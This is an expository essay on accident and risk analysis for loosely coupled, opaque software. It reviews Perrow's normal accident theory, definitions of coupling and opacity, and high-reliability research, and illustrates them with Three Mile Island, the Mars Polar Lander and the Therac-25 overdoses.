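# Accident analysis and risk frameworks for loosely coupled, opaque software systems

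## Coupling, opacity and the main ways of explaining accidents

Accident analysis uses whatever evidence remains to find out why an accident happened. Risk analysis is done beforehand, when an engineer examines a design for ways it could do harm. Most methods for both were developed for heavy, well-documented equipment in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and aviation. Much of today's software instead consists of separate programs, often owned by different companies, that exchange messages remotely, and nobody can fully explain how the whole works. If one of those programs learned its behaviour from data, there may be nobody who can fully explain even that program. Do risk principles developed for well-documented plants hold for software that is loosely coupled and hard to explain?

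The history of the methods gives some reason for doubt, because they have tended to follow disasters. Hollnagel and Speziali (2008), in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, trace the engineering techniques back to the 1960s. The fault tree, for instance, was developed in 1961 for a study of the Minuteman missile's launch controls. The methods began to cover human error in earnest after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and organisations and their "safety culture" after Chernobyl in 1986. Hollnagel and Speziali estimate that a method able to cope with a change in technology usually appears 20 years or more after the change.

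An accident is an unplanned event or process that ends in a loss people care about. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident under some conditions. For example, an administrator's password in a public file is a hazard, and if a stranger finds it and wipes the customer records, that is an accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that some accidents are inevitable in certain kinds of system, distinguished accidents from incidents by the extent of the damage. According to the blog post *Complexity, Coupling, and Catastrophe* (2010), he counted damage to a part or a single unit as only an incident, even if it stopped production. An accident had to damage a subsystem or the whole system, and either stop the output or force a prompt halt. This definition suits a power station better than it suits software, because a program can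 run at full speed for weeks while it does harm.

### Complexity and three uses of the word "coupling"

Perrow described systems along two dimensions. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or understand at the time. *When accidents are normal* quotes his description of components interacting "outside the normal production sequence, either by design or not by design". Hollnagel and Speziali list the signs he gave for it, most of which an engineer who runs a large web service would recognise: operators infer the state of the process from indirect readings; failed components are hard to isolate; components that are not adjacent in the production sequence share a common connection; there are unintended feedback loops; and specialised staff do not see how their piece depends on the rest.

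His other dimension is coupling. Tight coupling means parts have no slack between them, so trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order and only one route leads to the goal. There is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff, there are few substitutes beyond those the designers foresaw, and the only buffers are those they built in. In a loosely coupled system, the parts still affect each other but have slack, delay or substitutes between them. A system can be complex without being tightly coupled. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, an American health agency's summary of the book, notes that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

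Coupling has a different meaning in programming. Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, defined it as the strength of the association that a connection creates between two modules, where a module is a named block of program statements that other parts of the system can call. They were concerned with programmers who have to understand and change source code. When modules are strongly coupled, a change in one place causes errors in another, and repairing those errors requires further changes, a pattern they called "ripple" effects. If M modules share N items of data, an error can travel along N × M × (M − 1) direct paths, so three modules with 25 shared variables have 150 such paths. They recommended that a module address another only by its name and pass it the data it needs, with the contents of the called module left "unknown and irrelevant".

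That measure does not include time, so two modules can have the weakest possible module coupling and still leave people no time to act when one of them fails. The contents that Stevens and colleagues hid from the calling module were program text, which a programmer could read. Today the name may refer to another company's service or to a learned model, whose contents are unknown to everyone on the calling side but become relevant when it fails. Stevens and colleagues are unlikely to have wanted this side effect of their remedy, since they counted observability, the ease of seeing how and why a program acts, among the marks of good design.

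The organisation theorists Orton and Weick (1990) offered a third usage, quoted by the management site Leading Sapiens (2024). They classified systems by whether the parts respond to each other and whether each part keeps its own identity. A system is tightly coupled if its parts are responsive but not distinct, decoupled if they are distinct but not responsive, and loosely coupled if they are both. On this definition, one part of a loosely coupled system can still strongly influence another. The definition leaves out how fast the parts respond, which is Perrow's concern.

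A system can be loosely coupled under some of these usages but not others. In an online shop, for example, one service might accept orders and another charge the cards, with a queue of messages between them. The order service puts each message in the queue and carries on. Either team can rewrite its program without telling the other, provided the message format stays the same. The services are therefore loosely coupled as code, and they also pass Orton and Weick's test because they are distinct and responsive. But if the queue has room for 300,000 messages, orders arrive at 1,000 a second and the payment service stops, an empty queue fills in 300,000 ÷ 1,000 = 300 seconds. After those five minutes, the order service has to turn customers away or lose their orders, so the failure has spread from one service to the other, which the queue was meant to prevent.

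More generally, the slack is the free space in the queue divided by the difference between the rates at which messages arrive and leave. If the payment service merely slows to 900 messages a second, the shop has 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes. If the service stops during a sale that brings in 5,000 orders a second, the shop has one minute. Coupling in Perrow's sense therefore varies with traffic and cannot be read from the source code. Whether five minutes is enough depends on who or what has to respond. An automatic restart takes only 20 seconds, but an engineer woken by an alarm may still be looking for the right screen after five minutes. The queue is also a designed-in buffer of fixed size, which Perrow's list associates with tightly coupled systems.

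### Opacity and tractability

Slack helps only when people can work out what is going wrong. A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot find out why it produced a given output. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second occurs when the workings are open to view but people lack the technical skill to read them. The third comes from the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate.

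These are very different obstacles for an investigator. A court order or a contract clause can end secrecy, and an investigator can hire people with the missing skills. But neither disclosure nor expertise does much to explain a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training on examples rather than from rules written by a person. Even if the company hands over all of those numbers, experts may still be unable to say why the model gave a particular answer to a particular input.

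*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* fairly criticizes Burrell for sorting opacity into kinds without defining it, and connects her third kind with an older idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the steps that matter to its result. He had in mind computer simulations, which involve far more steps than anyone could follow. The definition is relative to a person and a time, and accident analysis needs both qualifications. A failure that baffled the operator on shift may be clear six months later to an investigator with the logs, although with a learned model the extra time and the logs may help very little.

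Tractability is a related idea from accident research. Hollnagel and Speziali call a system tractable if people know the principles on which it works, if it can be described simply and in few details, and above all if it does not change while it is being described. A home furnace is tractable, and so is a post office in normal operation. A hospital emergency department is not, because the work changes faster than anyone could write it down. Hollnagel and Speziali replace Perrow's complexity with tractability because "complexity" can mean a property of the system or of our descriptions of it, and in their view only the second can be defined precisely.

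Opacity and tractability overlap, but they diverge in software. Nobody can describe an emergency department completely, yet an investigator can ask a nurse why she gave a certain drug and usually get a usable answer. A learned model that its owner has stopped training is the reverse. It does not change, so it passes the test that Hollnagel and Speziali rate most important, and its arithmetic is recorded exactly. It fails the other two tests because its description contains an enormous number of details and people know only part of the principle by which those details produce an answer. Change in a system's behaviour over time is thus only one of the things that can make the system hard to describe, and it may not be the main one for this kind of component.

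### Chains, barriers and systems

Every method of investigation rests on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. The choice of model matters because investigators tend to find what their method leads them to look for, which Hollnagel and Speziali call "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". *Accident Analysis Models and Methods* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) puts the number of available tools at well over 100, but the models behind them fall into three families.

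The oldest family of models treats an accident as a chain of events. In Herbert Heinrich's domino model of 1931, the classic example, each event triggers the next, and removing one stops the sequence. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from the unwanted outcome and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could have produced it. According to Qureshi's *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (2008), such methods work well for broken components and human mistakes in fairly simple systems. In more complex systems, analysts who use them tend to classify anything that is not a technical failure as human error. An investigator who has found the "root cause" is also inclined to promise that removing it will prevent a recurrence, even though the same outcome may come about in several other ways. Opaque software adds a more basic difficulty,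 because the analyst has to explain why each event led to the next and cannot do so at the learned component.

The best-known model in the second family is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason introduced in 1990. An organisation's defences stand one behind another like slices of cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes briefly line up and a hazard passes through every slice. Some holes are active failures, the slips and violations of people close to the work. Others are latent conditions, which managers, designers and writers of procedures created long before, and which an organisation can look for and repair before anyone gets hurt. Researchers often call these models epidemiological, because a latent condition resembles a dormant infection. In Reason's 1997 version, latent conditions alone may be enough to cause an accident,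 without any unsafe act. To use the model, an investigator needs a list of the defences and some idea of what each was supposed to stop, but not a full description of the system. This makes the model attractive for software, where a team may know which checks surround an opaque component without knowing how the component works.

The picture does not show how the holes got there. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* illustrates this objection with the loss of Alaska Airlines flight 261 in 2000, when a worn screw-and-nut assembly in the tail of an MD-80 gave way and the aircraft fell into the Pacific. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing that assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval rose to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996 the schedule changed to once every eight months, which for Alaska meant about 2,550 hours.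 Committees that included regulators and manufacturers had shaped the maintenance standards throughout, and each step looked reasonable to the people who took it. Anyone could point to the holes after the crash, but before it there was nothing to report because the longer interval had become normal. Dekker argues that barrier models are static because they show the defects that a long drift leaves behind but cannot represent the drift itself.

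System models, the third family, explain accidents by the way the actions of people and machines combine, often through feedback loops. Each action makes sense locally, and no single failure explains the accident. The main examples are Jens Rasmussen's AcciMap; Nancy Leveson's STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control; and Erik Hollnagel's functional resonance method (FRAM), which is used to look for ordinary variations that reinforce one another. How much these models add is disputed. Underwood and Waterson think the difference from the later Swiss cheese model is subtle, though they also cite comparative studies in which the systemic methods gave a deeper account of how the whole system had contributed. The methods take more time and expertise, and as of 2013 practitioners had not widely adopted them. Their limited adoption is a weak argument against their merits, but it does mean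 they still had little track record outside research.

### The 2008 survey and its empty quarter

The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate had a practical reason to ask which family suits which system. Its industry had relied on one method of investigation since the 1990s, and the inspectorate wanted to know how that method compared with others. Hollnagel and Speziali collected 21 methods from the scientific literature and large research programmes, and removed those that overlapped or were not really methods for investigating accidents. Their summary says seven remained, but the body of their study describes nine, and the groups in the summary also add up to nine. They sorted these by the kind of system in which each method could produce an adequate explanation.

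| | Tractable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|
| **Loosely coupled** | AEB, HERA, root cause analysis, HINT | none |
| **Tightly coupled** | Swiss cheese, MTO, CREAM | STAMP, FRAM |

The four methods at the top left mostly treat failures one at a time. AEB (Accident Evolution and Barrier Analysis) sets out human and technical errors in two columns to identify which barrier could have interrupted the sequence. HERA, from European air traffic control, covers human error first and then working conditions. HINT, a Japanese method, applies root cause analysis to minor events with the aim of spotting trends before a serious accident. Below them, the Swiss cheese model and the Swedish industry's MTO (man, technology and organisation) deal with combinations of causes. CREAM, which is used to find the conditions under which people lose control of a situation, sits near the border and could in principle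 handle some intractable systems. Hollnagel devised both CREAM and FRAM, so he was classifying his own methods. The study disclaims any ranking and says that a simple method is the better choice for a simple accident.

No method appears in the top right, the area for systems that are both loosely coupled and hard to describe (intractable). Hollnagel and Speziali give a historical explanation. Industry in the 1930s was loosely coupled and tractable, but it became more tightly coupled and less tractable as automation spread, and methods were developed in response to the accidents that occurred. Few if any notable accidents happened in loosely coupled, intractable systems, which they took to be social systems such as universities and research companies, so nobody built a method for them. Five years later, Underwood and Waterson also left the area blank and gave a stronger version of the reason,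 saying that no major accident had happened in such systems.

This is weak evidence that such systems are safe. Neither study looked for accidents of that type. Investigators had traditionally looked at tightly coupled systems, and Hollnagel and Speziali observe that the systems in Perrow's book differed from one another almost only in complexity. The empty space reflects a lack of demand up to about 2008, when software made of many separate services, some of them opaque, had not yet given investigators much reason to fill it. Such software also does not fit the explanation's assumption that these systems are "social rather than technological".

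An investigator might borrow a method from a neighbouring group, but each has drawbacks. Root cause analysis suits loosely coupled systems, because removing one cause there has a fair chance of staying effective. But it traces events backwards, and Hollnagel and Speziali point out that nobody can do this in a system they cannot describe. FRAM can work with a poor description, since it deals in functions and does not need a fixed structure. However, it explains accidents through tight couplings between those functions, and it is not obvious what the explanation would be where the couplings are loose for most of the day. STAMP may suit these systems better, but Hollnagel and Speziali regard it as still under development. They also warn that it depends heavily on the quality of the information investigators have already gathered, which an opaque component does not provide.

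They also supply six questions for classifying an accident. Three concern tractability: whether something similar had happened before, whether the organisation had procedures ready, and whether people got the situation under control quickly. The other three concern coupling: whether the accident stayed within one subsystem, whether its consequences were of a familiar kind, and whether they were in proportion to the event that triggered it. An accident of a wholly new type is likely to have unfamiliar consequences too, so its novelty counts towards both "intractable" and "tightly coupled". An investigator who follows the questions will therefore seldom place an accident in the empty quarter, loosely coupled but intractable, whatever the system was like. The questions also classify the accident, not the system's usual condition. In the online shop, a payment failure that an engineer repairs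 in four minutes stays inside one subsystem and counts as loosely coupled, but the same failure repaired in six minutes does not.

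## Three Mile Island and normal accident theory

Perrow developed his ideas about complexity and coupling from one accident, the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Investigators had drawings of the plant's pipework and a log of events accurate to a tenth of a second, which is more than most software investigators have. Even so, the people in the control room misread the accident for hours.

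### The accident of 28 March 1979

Babcock & Wilcox made the TMI-2 reactor, which had two separate loops of water. In the primary loop, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to the steam generators. There the heat boiled water in the secondary loop, and the steam drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer controlled the pressure in the primary loop. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

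At about 4 a.m. the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* leaves open whether the fault was mechanical or electrical. Perrow (1981), in *Normal accident at three Mile Island*, thought it probably began with a faulty valve that let water into the equipment for cleaning the feedwater. The turbine shut down automatically, and then the reactor. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and the steam generators could no longer carry it away. The plant had a backup supply of feedwater, but someone had closed two of its valves for a test and forgotten to reopen them.

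Pressure in the primary loop rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have. When the pressure fell again, the valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The plant had installed this light after an earlier failure of the same valve, and Perrow called it a "parsimonious" repair. The operators could also have checked readings from the valve's drain pipe, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, which made those readings unreliable.

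Emergency pumps then started automatically and forced 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary loop. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. They had learned in training to fear "going solid", or letting the pressurizer fill completely, which makes the pressure hard to control, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Meanwhile, water in the loop was turning to steam, and the pressurizer level no longer showed whether water covered the core. The main coolant pumps began to vibrate, so the operators switched them off. The water level around the core dropped and the fuel overheated.

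The President's Commission estimated that the metal tubes enclosing the fuel had failed on about 90 percent of the rods. Hot metal also reacted with steam to produce at least 1,000 pounds of hydrogen, some of which ignited inside the containment building. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped the plant, while 7.5 million curies remained in the primary loop. Between 2.4 million and 13 million curies of noble gases also escaped. Even so, the NRC puts the average dose to the two million people nearby at about one millirem, a sixth of a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects. The main loss was the reactor, which never ran again. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency water on.

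The operators had reasons for what they did. One supervisor told investigators that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about". More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour and a half behind. The panel showed pressure and temperature but did not directly indicate that the two readings together meant the water was boiling. An operator attributed a spike of high pressure to a faulty instrument, which was reasonable because several instruments were faulty.

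### The chart and what it predicts

At a press conference two months after the accident, Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators. The company said that a single valve had broken, that the plant had the means to deal with it, and that the crew had failed to follow procedure. Perrow called this kind of accident "discrete", meaning that one thing fails, the rest of the system copes, and engineers can fix the fault afterwards. He thought Three Mile Island was a normal accident, a kind he identified by four features. Warnings make sense only in retrospect. Several pieces of design and equipment fail. Operators do things that nobody would call errors until the logic of the accident is understood. And the failures combine to do far more harm than they would separately, so that "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand".

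In 1981 Perrow still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as if they meant the same thing. In *Normal Accidents* three years later, he separated them and drew a chart with one axis for coupling and another for interactions, which ranged from linear (following the expected sequence of production) to complex. The table below gives some of his examples and the kind of authority he thought each type of system needed.

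| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, rail transport. Central authority | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft, space missions. Central and local authority at once |
| **Loosely coupled** | Most manufacturing, the post office. Either will do | Universities, research firms, mining. Local authority |

Perrow expected normal accidents in the top right cell, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. He did not think better management could prevent them, because complexity and tight coupling require opposite ways of assigning authority. In a complex system, nobody at headquarters can foresee every interaction, so the people closest to the equipment need the freedom to investigate and improvise. But if the system is also tightly coupled, one person's improvisation quickly affects everyone else, so people also need to follow a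 central plan they have rehearsed. Perrow thought no organisation could be good at both improvising and following a plan.

At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators used their judgement and cut the flow from the emergency pumps. A strict rule against cutting it would have saved the core. Babcock & Wilcox afterwards issued instructions that strongly favoured leaving the water on. According to Perrow, these proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company moved back towards the old instructions.

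Normal accident theory predicts that a complex and tightly coupled system will sooner or later have an accident through an unforeseen interaction of failures, however well people run it. Additional safety devices cannot remove this possibility because they add complexity. The theory does not specify how often these normal accidents happen, and it does not imply that they make up most accidents in such systems or that they will be catastrophic. Their severity depends on what the system contains, which is why a university can be complex without endangering a city.

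Perrow did once make a numerical forecast. In the 1981 article he counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island and expected about 16 more in the next five years. This forecast is hard to check because he did not define a near accident. He also thought that normal accidents in high-risk systems were rare enough to allow "another five or ten years of grace". Chernobyl followed in 1986, in a Soviet reactor of a different design. More than 45 years after Three Mile Island, the NRC still describes it as the most serious accident at a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Because the theory sets no time limit, years without a serious accident cannot refute it, but this also makes it less useful to someone deciding whether to build a plant.

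Perrow ended the 1981 article by recommending decentralised, loosely coupled alternatives to nuclear power, in which he expected people to suffer only "irritating but tolerable foul-ups". Under his theory, harm is still possible in such systems, but slack should give people time to contain a failure. Scott Snook later tested that expectation when he explained a deadly military accident in a loosely coupled organisation. Other researchers have tried to place AI on the chart.

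Perrow's later books took up software. The 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* added a postscript on the year-2000 problem, in which programs that stored only two digits of the year might fail at the same time in otherwise unconnected organisations. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he was fairly comfortable with the internet's decentralised structure and worried more about concentration, especially Microsoft's dominance. He criticised Microsoft's products for binding their parts together instead of keeping them modular. These worries are partly about common-cause failure, in which computers that never communicate can fail together because they run the same code. The chart does not show this kind of failure.

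### Organisations with unusually good records

A group at Berkeley, chiefly Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, looked instead for organisations that ran dangerous technology and hardly ever had a disaster. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Roberts suggested that an organisation counted as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

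The carriers seemed to have found a way around Perrow's dilemma about authority. Officers gave orders down an ordinary chain of command, but the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could abort a landing. At least three people controlled the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the officer in charge of flight operations, the "air boss", supervised them. Karl Weick and his colleagues later reduced the practices of such organisations to five habits:

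- They worry about failure and treat small errors as symptoms of larger problems.
- They resist simple explanations.
- They pay close attention to what is happening in day-to-day operations.
- They prepare to contain and recover from errors as well as to prevent them.
- In an emergency they let the person who knows most decide, whatever that person's rank.

Both camps accepted that complexity and tight coupling can in theory produce a system accident, but disagreed about whether people can manage the danger. The Berkeley studies give some reason for optimism, but *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) raises several doubts about how far it extends. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations for their good safety records, so the studies do not show that the organisations' practices caused those records. The researchers observed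 aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without much consequence. A sailor's power to abort a landing works because aborting leads only to a safe state, usually in nearly empty airspace. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing removes one hazard but may come close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway, and cannot see enough from the cockpit to know about the new hazard.

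The Berkeley researchers themselves reported the most serious limitation for software. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and that their processes had become stable and well understood. Air traffic control had worked in much the same way for 30 years when Leveson and colleagues wrote. A team that runs a learned model should probably adopt Weick's habits, but deferring to the person who knows most helps less when nobody knows why the model gave its answer.

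In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's normal accident theory against high reliability theory using the history of American nuclear weapons. This case should have favoured high reliability theory, because the military was disciplined and well funded and everyone wanted to avoid an accidental detonation. Sagan found a long series of alarming near misses and concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. Leveson and colleagues admire the research but doubt that it settles the matter. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and somebody or something stopped each near miss from becoming a disaster, so the same history can be evidence of luck or of effective defences. Neither theory includes a threshold for how many near misses would count against it, so Sagan's evidence could shift opinion but not decide the question.

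His work was more decisive about redundancy, the use of backups and duplicate checks, which the Berkeley group had counted among the strengths of these organisations. Sagan described three ways it can backfire: extra devices make a system more complicated, people take less care when they know someone else is also checking, and managers who feel protected run the system faster. Leveson and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by the kind of failure each side had in mind. A spare part protects well against the random failure of another part, but not against a design mistake, which the spare may share. The Space Shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber rings to seal a joint in its booster rocket. In 1986, managers judged a launch in cold weather safe partly because there was a second ring, but the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second.

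### The warnings before Three Mile Island

Another objection is that Three Mile Island, the accident on which Perrow built his theory, was not a normal accident in his sense. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, contrasts Perrow's technological explanation with one that blames management, particularly its failure to pass on information. He argues that management failures explain the accident well enough.

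The warnings were specific. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at only 9 percent power, and after about 20 minutes they stopped the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memorandum that at full power the core could well have been uncovered. According to the President's Commission, he wrote 13 months before Three Mile Island and urged "in the strongest terms" that operators receive clear instructions. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, and an official at the NRC had described the same danger, but none of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

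Perrow had already told this story in detail in 1981. The engineers' memorandum went to the customer service department, where it waited for months. When a colleague met the manager at the water cooler and asked about it, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the colleague unsure which problem he meant. Perrow did not blame bad management, because the manager had other urgent work and nobody knew which memorandum mattered until after the accident. The NRC was also receiving about 2,000 reports of safety-related events from power companies every year, and it had no reasonable system for analysing them.

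Perrow also linked the lost warning to coupling. A single plant is tightly coupled, but the nuclear industry around it was loosely coupled, made up of regulators, manufacturers, laboratories and about 70 other plants, each with its own concerns. This slack protected each organisation from the others' troubles, but Perrow noted that "loose coupling muffles warnings". He doubted that connecting all these organisations more closely would help, because the important signals would then be lost among all the others.

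This explains why an organisation might overlook one report among 2,000, but it is a weaker excuse for the delay in acting on the memorandum, whose author had already identified the signal, named the mistake and proposed a remedy. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox had a better, technical reason for the delay, because they feared that leaving the emergency water on would fill the pressurizer and damage the plant. But the company sent the warning to all its customers soon after the accident, so it could have done so before. The likelihood of such an accident could also be calculated. The Reactor Safety Study of 1974 had shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks that the NRC focused on. The President's Commission estimated from that study that an accident like this one should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run. Such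 an estimate requires a description of the plant and failure rates for its parts, and both existed for nuclear plants.

Hopkins therefore has the better explanation of why no one prevented this accident. Good management still might not be able to prevent every accident of this kind, since the next dangerous combination may be one that nobody has described. The President's Commission called an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable", but it meant inevitable given poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. Perrow believed that such accidents would occur even in the best plants, but Three Mile Island was not one of those, so it cannot show that he was right.

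### Whether coupling can be measured

Perrow gave no unit for coupling or complexity, which allows circular reasoning. An analyst who knows that an industry has had strange accidents may decide that it must be tightly coupled, and then cite the coupling to explain the accidents. In a note to the 1999 edition, which Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he may have inferred some positions on the chart from a rough idea of how often accidents occurred, and that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity". He suggested testing the scheme on new systems with more rigorous concepts.

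Perrow's account of Three Mile Island includes a measure of coupling that he could have used: how long the steam generators take to boil dry if the feedwater stops. In a Babcock & Wilcox plant this could happen in two or three minutes, whereas competing designs allowed 15 or 30. Engineers can calculate this time before anything goes wrong, just as they can calculate how long an online shop has before its message queue fills. But the measure also reveals a problem with Perrow's chart, because plants that share a single position on it have times that differ by a factor of five or more.

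Leveson and colleagues make the same complaint about whole industries. Perrow put space missions in the tightly coupled cell, although spacecraft designers prefer conservative, loosely coupled designs. Air traffic control, one of the optimists' main examples, is safe partly because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Engineers can therefore often choose how tightly to couple a system, though the choice involves a trade-off. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox arranged for its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine did. This made the reactors less dependent on the relief valve, but gave up the commercial advantage of keeping them running when the turbine stopped.

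The accident looks less tightly coupled than Perrow's theory requires when measured in time. The leak lasted more than two hours, and closing the block valve would have stopped it, as it had at Davis-Besse. The President's Commission distinguished large breaks, which leave operators too little time to do much, from small ones like this, which develop slowly. The operators had some time to act but did not know what to do. The accident therefore supports Perrow's claims about complexity better than his claims about coupling, and it suggests that slack may be little help to people who cannot understand the system.

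Leveson and colleagues also find that the chart matches accident rates poorly. Airlines and nuclear weapons are in the most dangerous cell but have very good safety records, while mining and much of manufacturing are elsewhere on the chart and have bad records. This comparison is not quite fair to Perrow, who predicted where accidents from unforeseen interactions would occur, not the total number of accidents. A mine can kill many people through familiar causes. Leveson and colleagues also use oil refineries and chemical plants as examples of dangerous manufacturing, but Perrow had listed toxic chemicals among his high-risk systems in 1981. However, this defence depends on separating his system accidents from ordinary component failures. As Leveson and colleagues point out, the only difference is whether anyone could have anticipated the sequence, and people can argue about that indefinitely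 after the event.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

The last objection matters most for software. Leveson and colleagues argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that produces its chemicals on schedule for years while poisoning the neighbours is reliable but unsafe. A plant can also be safe but unreliable, for example if it never opens and so produces nothing.

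Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its landing legs unfolded during descent, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The onboard software treated the signal as touchdown and switched off the engines too early, so the spacecraft crashed. The legs, the engines and the software had all worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would affect each other.

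Perrow counted a failure as an accident only if it damaged the system, so his theory starts from something breaking. Leveson and colleagues add that, read literally, his definition would exclude an event that killed hundreds of people but left the equipment intact. Part of this criticism is about wording. Perrow cared more about interactions than about the first fault, and in 1981 he called the particular trigger "relatively insignificant". His idea of complexity describes the lander well, but his definition of a normal accident, which requires several failures to combine, does not cover it.

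The example is harder for high-reliability researchers to explain. They assume that an organisation will avoid accidents if each person and part performs reliably, but each part of the lander did perform reliably. More redundancy would not have helped, because a second computer running the same software would have read the same signal and also shut off the engines.

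## The Therac-25 radiation machine and failure probabilities for software

When engineers add a backup to a design, they often calculate how much safer it has become. The calculation usually assumes that the backup and the original part fail independently. That assumption would have been wrong for two computers running the Mars Polar Lander's software. The calculation also went wrong for the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987.

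### Two ways to predict failures

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's components, works out the ways each could fail, and describes what the whole system would then do. A valve, for example, might stick open, stick shut or leak. Because the analyst considers failures one at a time, FMEA is good at finding single failures that cause harm but can miss harmful combinations.

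A fault tree starts from the hazard and covers combinations of causes. The analyst writes the hazard at the top, for example "the patient receives too high a dose", with its immediate causes underneath, then the causes of those. Each branch ends in a basic event, usually one with a known failure rate, such as a resistor burning out. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them must occur together. If two independent causes have probabilities p and q, the AND gate gives p × q and the OR gate gives p + q − pq. With probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500, the AND gate gives 1 in 500,000 and the OR gate gives about 3 in 1,000.

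The analyst therefore needs to know beforehand what the parts are, how each can fail and how often, how they affect each other, and whether their failures are independent. A resistor's failure rate comes from records of many identical resistors wearing out. A program does not wear out, but fails whenever circumstances trigger a mistake that has been in it from the start, so its failure rate depends on how people use it.

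### The overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fired electrons at a target and passed the resulting X-rays through a filter. The filter absorbed much of the radiation, so X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment. A rotating turntable placed the target and filter in the beam for X-ray treatment, or magnets that spread the beam for electron treatment. The main hazard was firing the stronger beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

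The older Therac-20 had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that block the beam unless the equipment is in place. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A single programmer had written the software over several years, reusing parts of a program for an earlier machine.

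On 21 March 1986, an operator at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The screen showed "beam ready", but when she started the treatment the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. Harmless stoppages were common, so she pressed a key to proceed. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

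The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator worked to reproduce the malfunction and found that it depended on how fast she typed. After she entered a prescription, the program spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that steered the beam, and it checked for corrections only at the start of that period. If she made a correction later in those eight seconds, it reached the part of the program that moved the turntable but not the part that set the beam, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The radiation overwhelmed the detectors, which gave a low reading. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which tasks running at the same time finish.

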